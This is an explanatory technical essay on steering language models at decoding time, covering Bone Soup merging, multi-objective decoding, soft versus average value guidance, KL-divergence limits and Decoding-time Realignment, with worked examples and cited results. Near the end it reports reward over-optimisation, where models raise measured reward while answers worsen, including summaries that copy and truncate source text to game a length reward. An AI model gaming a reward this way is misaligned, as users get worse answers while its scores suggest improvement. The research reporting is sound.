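For the 70/30 user and *b* = 0.8, the coefficients are 0.83 and 0.17, since 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 is about 0.7. The software then averages the backbones with these coefficients. Rewarded Soups with λ = μ is the special case *b* = 1, where each backbone trains on a single reward.

A user whose preference is more extreme than any backbone mixture gets a negative coefficient. With *b* = 0.6, a user who cares only about the first objective gets λ = (3, −2), and the merged model is

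3θ₁ − 2θ₂ = θ₁ + 2 × (θ₁ − θ₂)

The software starts at the first backbone and moves away from the second by twice the distance between them. This extrapolation magnifies any errors in the difference between the two backbones. At *b* = 0.51 the coefficients would be 25.5 and −24.5, so *b* should not be too close to 0.5. *Bone Soups* attributes this problem to poor linear mode connectivity between backbones that are too similar, but the size of the coefficients seems a more direct explanation.

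Applying the recipe to the two toy rewards shows where it helps. The table lists how much weighted reward each method loses compared with the exact optimum:

| Preference weights (r₁, r₂) | Averaging with λ = μ | Bone Soup, b = 0.6 | Bone Soup, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.836 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0 | 0.874 | 0.498 |

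Bone Soup is far better for balanced preferences but worse for the user who wants only r₁. That user could use the model trained on r₁, which is perfect for them here because training in this toy example always reaches the exact optimum.

*Bone Soups* found that extrapolated models could beat single-objective models even on the objectives those models were trained for. In a question-answering task, a model trained only for factuality drifted quickly from its starting point and hit the KL limit, which ended training early. Training on mixed rewards was steadier and produced a more factual model, even though factuality had a smaller weight in the reward. This is probably because one reward model can correct another's mistakes.

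To choose *b*, *Bone Soups* trains backbones with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps and keeps the value with the largest hypervolume. In question answering, 0.6 did best in the short runs for all three pairs of objectives. After full training, each value was best for one pair, by a small margin, so the short runs are only a rough guide. The exact mixture doesn't seem critical, since eight other matrices with dominant weights between 0.6 and 0.8 also beat single-reward training.

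Solving for λ matters more. When *Bone Soups* kept the backbones but merged them with λ = μ, the merged models did worse than Rewarded Soups on factuality against completeness and only slightly better on the other two pairs. This makes sense because, with *b* = 0.6, such a merge can't represent a preference more lopsided than 60/40.

An optional last step extends the merged model's total change from the starting model by 10% to 50%. This improved the results for helpfulness and harmlessness, but any merged model could use this step, so the gains from it are not evidence for mixed rewards.

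### What the theorem proves

Xie and colleagues prove that Bone Soup beats averaging with λ = μ under certain conditions. There are two objectives, and each reward has the form

rᵢ(θ) = rᵢ(θᵢ) − kᵢ × (distance from θ to θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the best possible set of weights for objective *i*, and kᵢ is a positive number, different for the two objectives, that sets how fast the reward falls as the weights move away from θᵢ. This assumes that the rewards are quadratic and that their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, are proportional to the identity matrix, so each reward curves equally in every direction.

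For any *b* between 0.5 and 1, Bone Soup then earns a higher weighted reward whenever μ₁ lies between

(1 − √(2b² − 2b + 1)) / 2 and (1 + √(2b² − 2b + 1)) / 2

For *b* = 0.6 this range runs from 0.14 to 0.86, and for *b* = 0.8 from 0.09 to 0.91. It always covers at least 71% of the possible preferences, but the theorem guarantees nothing for the most extreme ones.

However, this comparison only considers λ = μ. Rame and colleagues had already shown that, under the same assumption, the exact optimum lies on the line between the single-objective models, at coefficients proportional to μᵢ × kᵢ. If k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 4, a user with equal weights should get λ = (0.2, 0.8). A developer who tuned λ on validation prompts could therefore match or beat Bone Soup in every case the theorem covers.

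The case for mixed rewards is stronger when the curvature varies with direction, as in Xie and colleagues' example, where r₂ is four times as sharp along *y* as along *x*. This variation violates the theorem's assumptions and moves the optimum off the line, where no average of the single-objective models can reach it. For a class of rewards that includes this example, Rame and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from using the best average. The bound grows with the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. In the example, the bound is about 0.62 and the actual loss is 0.26.

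The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that every training run reaches its exact optimum, so the experiments are better evidence for Bone Soup than the proof is. Bone Soup's larger hypervolume on most tasks is particularly useful evidence because hypervolume doesn't depend on which user receives which result. A poor choice of λ for the Rewarded Soups baseline therefore can't explain much of the difference.

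### Alternatives to merging

Before Lee and colleagues wrote the preference into the prompt, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Rewards-in-Context*. They put numbers for several rewards in the prompt and use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, to teach it to respond accordingly. For each user, the software adjusts these numbers to suit the user's preference weights. This avoids reinforcement learning, but the model has to respond to small differences between numbers in its prompt. *Bone Soups* argues that language models do this poorly, and reports controllability scores of 0.80 to 0.85 for Rewards-in-Context, compared with 1.00 for Bone Soup on the same tasks.

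Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, keeps all the single-objective models and mixes their outputs. As Xie and colleagues describe it, every model scores the next token, and the software adds up the scores with coefficients derived from the user's preference. In the simplest version the coefficients are the preference weights themselves:

P_new(token | text) ∝ P₁(token | text)^μ₁ × P₂(token | text)^μ₂

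The formula has a good theoretical basis. If each model is ideally tuned from the same reference with the same β, its probability for a complete answer is proportional to P_ref × exp(rᵢ/β). Multiplying the two models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its preference weight, gives

P_ref × exp((μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂)/β)

This is the ideal model for the user's weighted reward. As with GenARM, the match is exact only for complete answers.

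MOD is also a form of guided decoding. Adding the two models' implicit values to the reference model at γ = 1 gives the same formula, since P_ref cancels. MOD therefore also tends to underrate balanced answers, as combined implicit values do. Averaging the models' weights avoids running several models at once but adds a further approximation. In an image-captioning test by Rame and colleagues, mixing the outputs did better than averaging the weights.

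Separate models also take less storage if they share most of their weights. Rame and colleagues tuned their language models with LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights fixed. A developer could keep one shared model and store a small adapter for each user, but every adapter would still need its own training run.

A network can avoid those runs by generating the adapter from the preference weights, as in PARM's reward model. The same design could produce a preference-specific base model. Fu and colleagues mention a related method that builds the preference into a language model's weights during tuning, so one trained model serves every setting. Adding a new objective would still require retraining.

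## Can guidance reach everything that retraining can?

In theory, a value model can reproduce any model that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce from the same base model. This follows from a formula for the best possible retrained model. But most value models predict a different quantity from the one the formula requires, and all of them make errors. The formula also doesn't cover some kinds of training.

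### The ideal retrained model is a reweighted base model

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model. If training could give the complete answers to a prompt any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

P\*(answer) = P_base(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P_base × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives β × log(P\* / P_base) + β × log Z. Now put this into the training objective for any candidate model P. The P_base terms cancel, leaving

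β × log Z − β × KL divergence of P from P\*

The first term is the same for every P, and KL divergence is zero when P equals P\* and positive otherwise. P\* is therefore the only optimum, and any other model falls short by β times its KL divergence from P\*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

Language models write one token at a time, so we also need the formula for the next token. Adding up P\* over all the answers that continue with a given token gives

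P\*(token | text) ∝ P_base(token | text) × E[exp(reward / β) | text + token]

where E is an average over the base model's own completions. If we define

V\*(text) = β × log E[exp(reward / β) | text]

this is the guided decoding formula with γ = 1/β and V\* as the value. Researchers call V\* the soft value, and it is the same V\* that appeared with implicit value models. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out, sampling token by token with the true values gives exactly the ideal distribution over complete answers.

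A fixed base model guided by a perfect soft value model would therefore produce every answer with the same probability as the ideal retrained model. If the two differ in practice, at least one of them is an approximation, or the training did something other than reweight the base model's answers.

### Average value and soft value

Most explicit value models, including those of Mudgal and colleagues and Han and colleagues, predict the average reward of the base model's completions. The soft value exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, so completions with high rewards count for more. They should, because guidance continues after the current token. If an opening sometimes leads to an excellent answer, later guidance can steer towards it, so the opening is worth more than the average reward of its completions.

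Suppose β = 0.2, so that γ = 1/β = 5, and the base model is equally likely to start with token A or token B. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. After B, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so B's average value is 0.4. B's soft value is 0.2 × log(0.4 × e⁵ + 0.6) = 0.82.

| | Average-value guidance | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of B | 0.40 | 0.82 |
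| Chance of choosing A | 62% | 17% |
| Chance of choosing B | 38% | 83% |
| Expected reward | 0.685 | 0.907 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Reward − β × KL divergence | 0.614 | 0.717 |

The expected rewards assume that guidance also acts on the later tokens, which raises the chance of the good ending after B from 40% to 99%. The base model's expected reward without guidance would be 0.45.

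The exact solution moves further from the base model, but it has a higher expected reward at the same KL divergence. At β = 0.4, its KL divergence is about 0.35, like that of average-value guidance in the table, and its expected reward is 0.74. Increasing γ doesn't bring average-value guidance up to the exact solution's reward. Its expected reward peaks at about 0.69 near γ = 4 and falls to 0.56 at γ = 20, because it chooses A more and more often, while the exact solution's expected reward approaches 1.

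When guidance is weak, the soft value is roughly the average reward plus 1/(2β) times the variance of the reward. The two kinds of guidance therefore nearly agree if β is large, or if the rewards vary about equally after every candidate token. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward that any completion could earn.

Average values are more practical because they are easier to combine for several objectives and the same values work at any γ, whereas soft values change with β. This dependence on β is also why Decoding-time Realignment, which uses a single tuned model to imitate other KL penalties, is only approximate.

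### What the optimality proofs cover

Mudgal and colleagues prove that average-value guidance is optimal, but only for their token-by-token tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. In that tradeoff, expected reward is calculated as if the base model will write the rest of the response without guidance. Choosing A 62% of the time is best under that assumption, but the assumption is false when guidance also acts on the next token.

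Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is "more restrictive" than ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises complete answers, so the theorem doesn't show that tokenwise guidance gives the best tradeoff between reward and KL divergence for whole answers. In their experiments, choosing among chunks or among complete answers consistently gave a better tradeoff than tokenwise guidance.

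Han and colleagues make the stronger claim, in their Proposition 3.1, that average-value guidance maximises the expected reward of complete answers under a limit on KL divergence. The example with A and B is a counterexample, since the exact solution earns 0.74 and average-value guidance earns 0.685 at the same KL divergence. Their proof correctly writes the total gain in terms of improvements at individual steps, but then optimises each step separately, ignoring how an early choice affects the texts from which later choices start. The proof also allows a different guidance strength for each unfinished text, whereas the method uses one γ throughout. Average-value guidance can still be a good approximation, and their experimental results don't depend on the proof.

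*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind MODPO) raised this objection to both methods. In its example, a safe opening always gets a reward of 0.1, while a risky one gets 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, average-value guidance always takes the safe opening and gets 0.1, while the exact solution gets 1.

### Learning the soft value

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards for the base model's possible completions of an unfinished text. This distribution can be used to compute the soft value for any β without retraining the network.

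The tests used maths problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward distribution reduces to a probability of success. Average and soft values then rank tokens in the same order, unlike in the example with A and B, but they weight them differently. At the usual setting of 1/β = 10, doubling the probability of success roughly doubles a token's weight in the exact solution, unless the probability is tiny. Average-value guidance changes the weight too much when success is likely, multiplying it by 90 as the probability rises from 45% to 90%, and too little when success is rare, multiplying it by only 1.1 as the probability rises from 1% to 2%.

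The base models were two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the Q♯ network had 1 billion:

| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Average-value guidance: accuracy (KL) | Q♯: accuracy (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school maths | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1, school maths | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| Llama 3, competition maths | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
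| Llama 3.1, competition maths | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

Q♯ cut the KL divergence by roughly half or more in every case, as expected from the theory. Its lead in accuracy is weaker evidence for the soft value because Q♯ also trains its network differently. It predicts a distribution instead of using squared-error regression, and it adds a second round of training on partly guided text. Together, these two changes added two to three points on validation problems, which is more than Q♯'s lead over average-value guidance on the tests.

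Later papers also use soft values. *PITA* (2025) proves that they are optimal by working backwards from the last token. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary average values and explains that the value of continuing has to include future KL penalties. But the two are still easy to confuse. For example, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) gives the optimal formula but describes its value term as expected future reward.

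The soft value can also be harder to learn, because a few rare, high-reward completions may dominate it. Suppose a completion of some opening earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. At 1/β = 10, the successes account for 96% of the average of exp(reward/β). But a sample of 100 completions has a 90% chance of containing no successes.

### Tokens outside the shortlist

Even a perfect value model can't help a token it never scores. Suppose the best next token has a base probability of 0.1% and a value 2 points above all the others. At γ = 4, exact guidance would raise its probability to 75%. If the token is not on the shortlist, it isn't scored, and its probability stays at about 0.1% at best. The shortlist therefore causes the largest errors where the base model is most mistaken.

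Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with a shortlist of five tokens on a task that required writing a correct series of calls to a home-search service. Guidance raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9% when the prompt only explained the service, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when it also included a worked example. The gain in percentage points was about twice as large once the example had made good candidates more likely. Han and colleagues didn't vary the size of the shortlist, so we can't tell how much of the remaining failure it caused. But the pattern fits the argument in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) that methods that sample candidates are limited by the candidates the base model produces. The method in that paper uses the reward model's gradients to insert a few extra tokens that nudge the text in a better direction.

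### Small errors over long answers

Small errors in the values can add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the base model chooses with equal probability. An answer is acceptable only if it contains no *c*, so exact guidance chooses *a* and *b* half the time each. If the value model overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, measured on exp(V\*/β), the factor that multiplies the base probability, guidance chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. After 100 tokens, about 19% of the total probability is on different answers than it would be under exact guidance. After 1,000 tokens it is about 55%, and after 10,000 about 98%. The reward doesn't fall, because every answer is still acceptable.

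In another of the paper's examples, the reward does fall. Each token is 0 or 1, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. With the chosen KL penalty, exact guidance picks 1 about 73% of the time. The example then uses a value model that scores only the text before the latest token. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they are the same for both candidate tokens, so guidance has no effect and the average reward stays at 0.5.

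*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general upper bound on the misplaced probability. If the value errors are equally large at every step, the bound grows with the square root of the answer's length. It also grows exponentially with guidance strength. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 5, it multiplies the combined value error by about 11,000, so it's too loose to predict what happens in practice.

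Errors don't build up in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some reward, even a slightly wrong one. An explicit value model's scores aren't guaranteed to be consistent, because it estimates each unfinished text separately. But every retrained model is the optimal solution for the reward implied by its own log-ratios. This suggests that retrained models are less prone to this buildup of errors, although the implied reward may still be wrong.

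Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the software backtrack, so a misleading score doesn't commit it to a bad opening. At each step, their method, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the value model. They prove that, for a broad class of value errors, VGB's accuracy doesn't get worse as outputs get longer. In tests that included balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods, though backtracking takes extra steps.

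### Answers the base model almost never writes

Some good answers are so improbable under the base model that finding them is impractical. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) explains that best-of-*K* sampling needs a very large number of samples if the base model gives high-reward answers much less probability than the target model does. The usual measure of this gap is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target model to its probability under the base model.

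Token-level guidance can sometimes avoid the need for so many attempts. Suppose an answer needs 100 specific tokens in a row, and the base model gives each a probability of one half. On its own, the model would write the whole answer about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but a perfect value model only has to pick the better of two tokens 100 times.

Such a value model is hard to train. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, a training set of 96,000 answers, the largest in Han and colleagues' test of accuracy, has a 91% chance of containing no successes for the value model to learn from.

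Retraining by reinforcement learning also depends on finding good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study models that reweight a base model's answers using a fixed set of features. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from partly trained models. Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers people have to rate, but not the number the computer has to generate.

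A moderate KL penalty limits the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 1/β = 5, the ideal model makes an answer at most e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as the base model does. At 1/β = 20, the limit is about 485 million times. Rare answers are therefore an obstacle mainly when a developer wants the model to behave very differently from the base model, and in that case they hinder both approaches.

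### Training that does more than reweight

Supervised fine-tuning on new material can add information that neither the base model nor the reward contains. Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer questions about a product launched after the base model was trained. Fine-tuning on the product's manual can teach the model the new facts. In theory, the fine-tuned model is still a reweighting of the base model, because the base model gives every possible text some probability. But to reproduce that reweighting, a value model would have to prefer the correct product codes and dates at every step, so it would need to learn the manual too. Guidance would then not reduce the amount to be learned, and a small value model might not have enough capacity to learn it.

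Developers also don't always use a KL penalty. *VIMPO* (2026) notes that reducing or removing it can improve performance on some reasoning tasks. Without a penalty, the ideal model would write only the highest-reward answers. In practice, the trained model depends on which answers training explores and when it stops, so the reweighting formula no longer predicts the result.

In other cases, retraining fails to reach a solution that guidance finds. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model a shortcut: pick the first step at random, then follow that path to its end. With five paths, this works 20% of the time. The simple reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better than the shortcut, and DPO itself fell to zero accuracy.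 Q♯ and average-value guidance came close to perfect accuracy. The correct path was not rare, so the training algorithms caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard to unlearn once it is in the weights.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

How far can any method raise the reward without moving too far from the base model? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact limit from the reweighting formula. The ideal model's gain in average reward is

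β × (KL divergence of P\* from P_base + KL divergence of P_base from P\*)

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the example with A and B, the two terms are 0.951 and 1.336, so the gain is 0.2 × 2.287 = 0.457. This is the difference between the exact solution's reward of 0.907 and the base model's 0.45. No method, whether guidance or retraining, can gain more with the same KL divergence from the base model.

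Before any training, a developer can estimate the largest possible gain in average reward at a given β. The base model answers a prompt many times, and each answer gets a weight of exp(reward/β). The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. For example, if four answers have rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.5, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The average reward rises from 0.375 to 0.723, a gain of 0.348. The KL divergence is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight, or 0.34 here. Repeating this for other values of β gives the whole tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though a small β requires more.

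They compared the limit with actual methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe replies to prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. Best-of-*K* sampling stayed close to the limit for every *K* from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, another widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good training settings. So the retrained models people build can be far from the ideal one that perfect guidance would match. The comparison didn't include token-level guidance, so we can't tell from it whether guided decoding gets closer to the limit than retraining does.

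*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-*K* sampling matches the ideal solution for long texts in a per-token sense, assuming that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and that the reward is a sum of local scores. But *K*, the number of samples, has to grow exponentially with the length of the text. At 0.05 units of KL divergence per token, a 200-token answer requires about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer about 5 × 10²¹.

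All these limits concern the reward that the method optimises, which may not be what the user wants. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the ideal model makes that answer e^(0.5/β) times more likely relative to correctly rated ones, a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1. A perfect value model and perfect retraining would both reproduce this mistake exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging several reward models reduces the damage if their errors are independent and cancel out on average, but a bias that all the models share would remain.

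## What does the strength setting do to the outputs?

Raising the guidance strength γ favours tokens with higher values over tokens with lower ones. To see by how much, divide the guided decoding formula for one candidate token, A, by the same formula for another, B. The rescaling factor cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log-odds of A over B = base log-odds of A over B + γ × (V(A) − V(B))

If token A's value is 0.2 above token B's, raising the strength γ by 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^0.2, or 1.22, and raising it by 10 multiplies them by 7.4. Two tokens with equal values keep their original odds at every strength.

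At γ = 0, the base model's outputs are unchanged. When γ is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the token the value model scored highest, however improbable that token was under the base model. As γ rises from zero, a token gains probability only while its value is above the average value under guidance. This average also rises, so a token with a middling value may gain probability at first and then lose it.

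### One path for each preference

With one base model and one value model, changing γ can only move the next-token probabilities along a single path, from the base model's probabilities toward all the probability being on the highest-valued token. Suppose the base model is about to start an email, and a value model for formality has scored three greetings. "Hi" has a base probability of 0.90 and a value of 0.3, "Hello" has 0.09 and 0.5, and "Dear" has 0.01 and 0.8.

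| γ | Hi | Hello | Dear | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.476 | 0.236 | 0.289 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.384 | 0.232 | 0.384 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.681 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.974 | 0.79 |

With greedy decoding, the email starts with "Hi" until γ reaches about 9 and with "Dear" after that. It never starts with "Hello" because, by the log-odds rule, "Hello" becomes more likely than "Hi" only at γ = 11.5, and "Dear" is already more likely than both by then. The email would start with "Hello" at some strengths if "Hello" had at least a sixth of the base probability of "Hi", but it has only a tenth.

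Increasing the strength can therefore skip an intermediate output. Sampling makes the jump more gradual but doesn't remove it. At γ = 9, the average formality is 0.54, close to that of "Hello", but only 23% of the emails start with "Hello", while 38% start with "Hi" and 38% with "Dear". A user who asked for medium formality would mostly get emails that are too casual or too formal.

A shortlist limits the possible outputs. If the software keeps only the two most probable tokens, it removes "Dear", and "Hello" scores highest whenever γ is above 11.5. A high γ then produces a moderately formal greeting instead of the most formal one.

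Changing the preference weights μ changes which outputs win as the strength γ increases. Suppose that a second value model, for warmth, gives "Hi" 0.5, "Hello" 0.8 and "Dear" 0.2. For a user who weights formality and warmth equally, the combined values are 0.40, 0.65 and 0.50, and "Hello" wins at every γ above about 9.2. μ sets the direction of the change and γ sets its size, so an output that no strength can reach under one set of weights may be easy to reach under another.

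A setting of 1 in one paper may be stronger than a setting of 5 in another, because the effect of a setting depends on the scale of the values and the exact formula. If the formality scores were ten times larger, "Dear" would overtake "Hi" at γ = 0.9 instead of 9. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ARGS that adds the weighted value to the token's probability instead of its logarithm. With that formula, "Dear" would win at a weight of only 1.8.

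### How far a given strength can move the model

If the values have known limits, so does the effect of guidance. For values between 0 and B and answers of at most T tokens, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that

KL divergence from the base model ≤ γ × T × B

The proof bounds the factor by which guidance multiplies the probability of each token in an answer. The logarithm of this factor is γV minus the logarithm of the rescaling total. No value is negative, so the total is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least 0. Each token therefore contributes at most γB, and T tokens contribute at most γTB.

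For B = 1 and 200 tokens, the bound is 200 at γ = 1, which rules out very little. It is 2 at γ = 0.01. We can get a tighter bound from the variance of the values. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the fact that a small change to the logits produces a KL divergence of about half the variance of that change, measured under the base model's probabilities. With a value model the change is γV, so

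KL divergence per token ≈ γ² × variance of V / 2

Values between 0 and B have a variance of at most B²/4. This limits the KL divergence to γ²B²/8 per token, however large γ is. For the 200-token answer, the total limit is 0.25 at γ = 0.1 and 0.0025 at γ = 0.01.

These divergences are small. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.25 can change the share of answers with any particular property, such as containing a joke, by at most 35 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.0025 by at most 3.5 points. In practice the change is usually smaller, since most tokens barely affect the expected reward. A weak setting is therefore safe, but it can't make the model do something it otherwise almost never does.

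The first gains in value add the least KL divergence from the base model for their size. While γ is small, the average value of the next token rises in proportion to γ, whereas the KL divergence rises with the square of γ. Doubling a weak setting therefore roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence.

### Imitating other KL penalties

Retraining also has a strength setting, the KL penalty β, but changing it normally requires another training run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to change it during generation, using only the reference model and one model tuned from it.

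The proof starts from the reweighting identity, by which the ideal model at penalty β gives each answer a probability proportional to P_ref × exp(reward/β). Dividing the penalty by γ multiplies the exponent by γ:

P_(β/γ)(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β)^γ

For a given prompt, exp(reward/β) is proportional to P_β/P_ref. Substituting this removes the reward from the formula:

P_(β/γ)(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer)^(1−γ) × P_β(answer)^γ

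Ideal models trained at different KL penalties are therefore all geometric mixtures of the same two models. If the available model was tuned at β = 0.1, then γ = 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.2 and γ = 2 to a penalty of 0.05.

The software can't rescale over all possible answers, so it applies the mixture to each token. In logits this is simple:

new logits = γ × tuned model's logits + (1 − γ) × reference model's logits

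If a token's logit is 1.0 in the reference model and 1.6 in the tuned one, the combined logit is 1.3 at γ = 0.5 and 2.2 at γ = 2. This method is guidance by an implicit value model, with the reference as the base model, so it is exact at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At other settings it is approximate, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond both models.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models at several penalties and comparing them with the mixtures. In the main test, which used summaries of Reddit posts, they tuned a T5-Large model at β = 0.1 and tried six values of γ from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 then compared summaries of 1,000 test posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates against the reference model, even when γ was well above 1. With both methods, some settings above 1 beat the model tuned at β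 = 0.1, so the original penalty had been too strict.

Liu and colleagues also took pairs of summaries that people had already compared and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The mixtures matched the retrained models less closely on this measure, staying close at low γ but diverging as γ increased. Two models can win equally often while assigning quite different probabilities, so this test is stricter. The result suggests that high γ settings are useful for finding a good penalty but don't reproduce the model that training at that penalty would give.

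The method can also save a developer from retraining at every candidate penalty. Liu and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 2 for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model tuned at β = 0.1. The score on a conversation test was near its peak at γ = 1 and almost as high at γ = 0.5. They then retrained the model once, at the penalty corresponding to γ = 0.5, which is β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on that test, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in mathematics.

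The text degraded at high settings of the strength γ. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at γ = 0. At γ = 1/6 it expressed disapproval but still offered an overview, and at γ = 1 it advised strongly against the idea. At γ = 10 it still refused, but its words ran together and its grammar broke down. Text from a PaLM 2 model also degraded when the task was to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as ordinary prose without adding claims. The model invented claims at γ = 0.011 and kept to the given arguments at γ = 2. At γ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

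### Length and formality

Han and colleagues tested whether changing γ could gradually adjust the style of the outputs. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions and trained two value models of the same size on answers about 15,000 topics, one for brevity and one for formality. The brevity reward was calculated from the answer's length, and the formality reward came from a small classifier.

The average number of words per answer fell steadily as γ rose. The evidence for formality consists of examples. When asked to explain data compression, the model began with a self-described dad joke and emojis at a low setting and gave a technical definition at a high one.

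Han and colleagues conclude that their method can reach any desired point on the length scale. Their result supports this for average length, but an average can change smoothly while individual answers jump between short and long, as in the greeting example. Length is probably one of the easier properties to control gradually because it depends on many small decisions about whether to add a detail or stop, whereas formality may depend more on a few early words.

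### When more reward means worse answers

Past some strength, the measured reward may keep rising while the answers get worse. This is the over-optimisation that a KL penalty is meant to prevent in training, and guidance causes it in the same way. Suppose that the value model overrates emails starting with "Dear", and that their true value to the user is 0.1 instead of 0.8:

| γ | Measured average value | True average value |
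|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.316 |
| 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.322 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Mild guidance helps slightly, because "Hello" gains more probability than "Dear". Strong guidance selects the token whose value the value model overestimates most. A developer who saw only the measured value would choose the worst setting in the table.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a real model, Qwen3-8B. They applied ARGS at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the guided answers with unguided ones. They saw no sign of the problem at 0.5. At higher strengths the reward rose, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from over-steering, where γ is so large that the text degenerates and the measured reward also falls. The drop in reward makes over-steering easier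 to notice.

Retrained models can also earn more reward while producing worse outputs. In Han and colleagues' summarisation tests, PPO earned a higher conciseness reward than value guidance, but GPT-4 judged its summaries to be worse. Liu and colleagues deliberately created a simple case of this by rewarding summaries only for having a length between 40 and 50, which a model could achieve by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point. As γ rose, both the retrained models and the mixtures earned more reward, but their summaries got worse.

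Errors in the value model add to the errors in the reward. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no value is wrong by more than η, the errors can move at most tanh(γη/2) of the probability at a token to the wrong candidates. For η = 0.1, this limit is 5% at γ = 1, 46% at γ = 10 and 76% at γ = 20. Strong guidance probably also makes the errors larger, because it leads to texts unlike those the value model was trained on.

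When Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token at 2, quality no longer declined, even at the higher strengths. But a cap also hides the difference between good answers and excellent ones. In another of their tests, capping the reward removed nearly all the benefit of a value model, cutting the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, compared with 2.95 for the base model.

### Choosing one strength for everything

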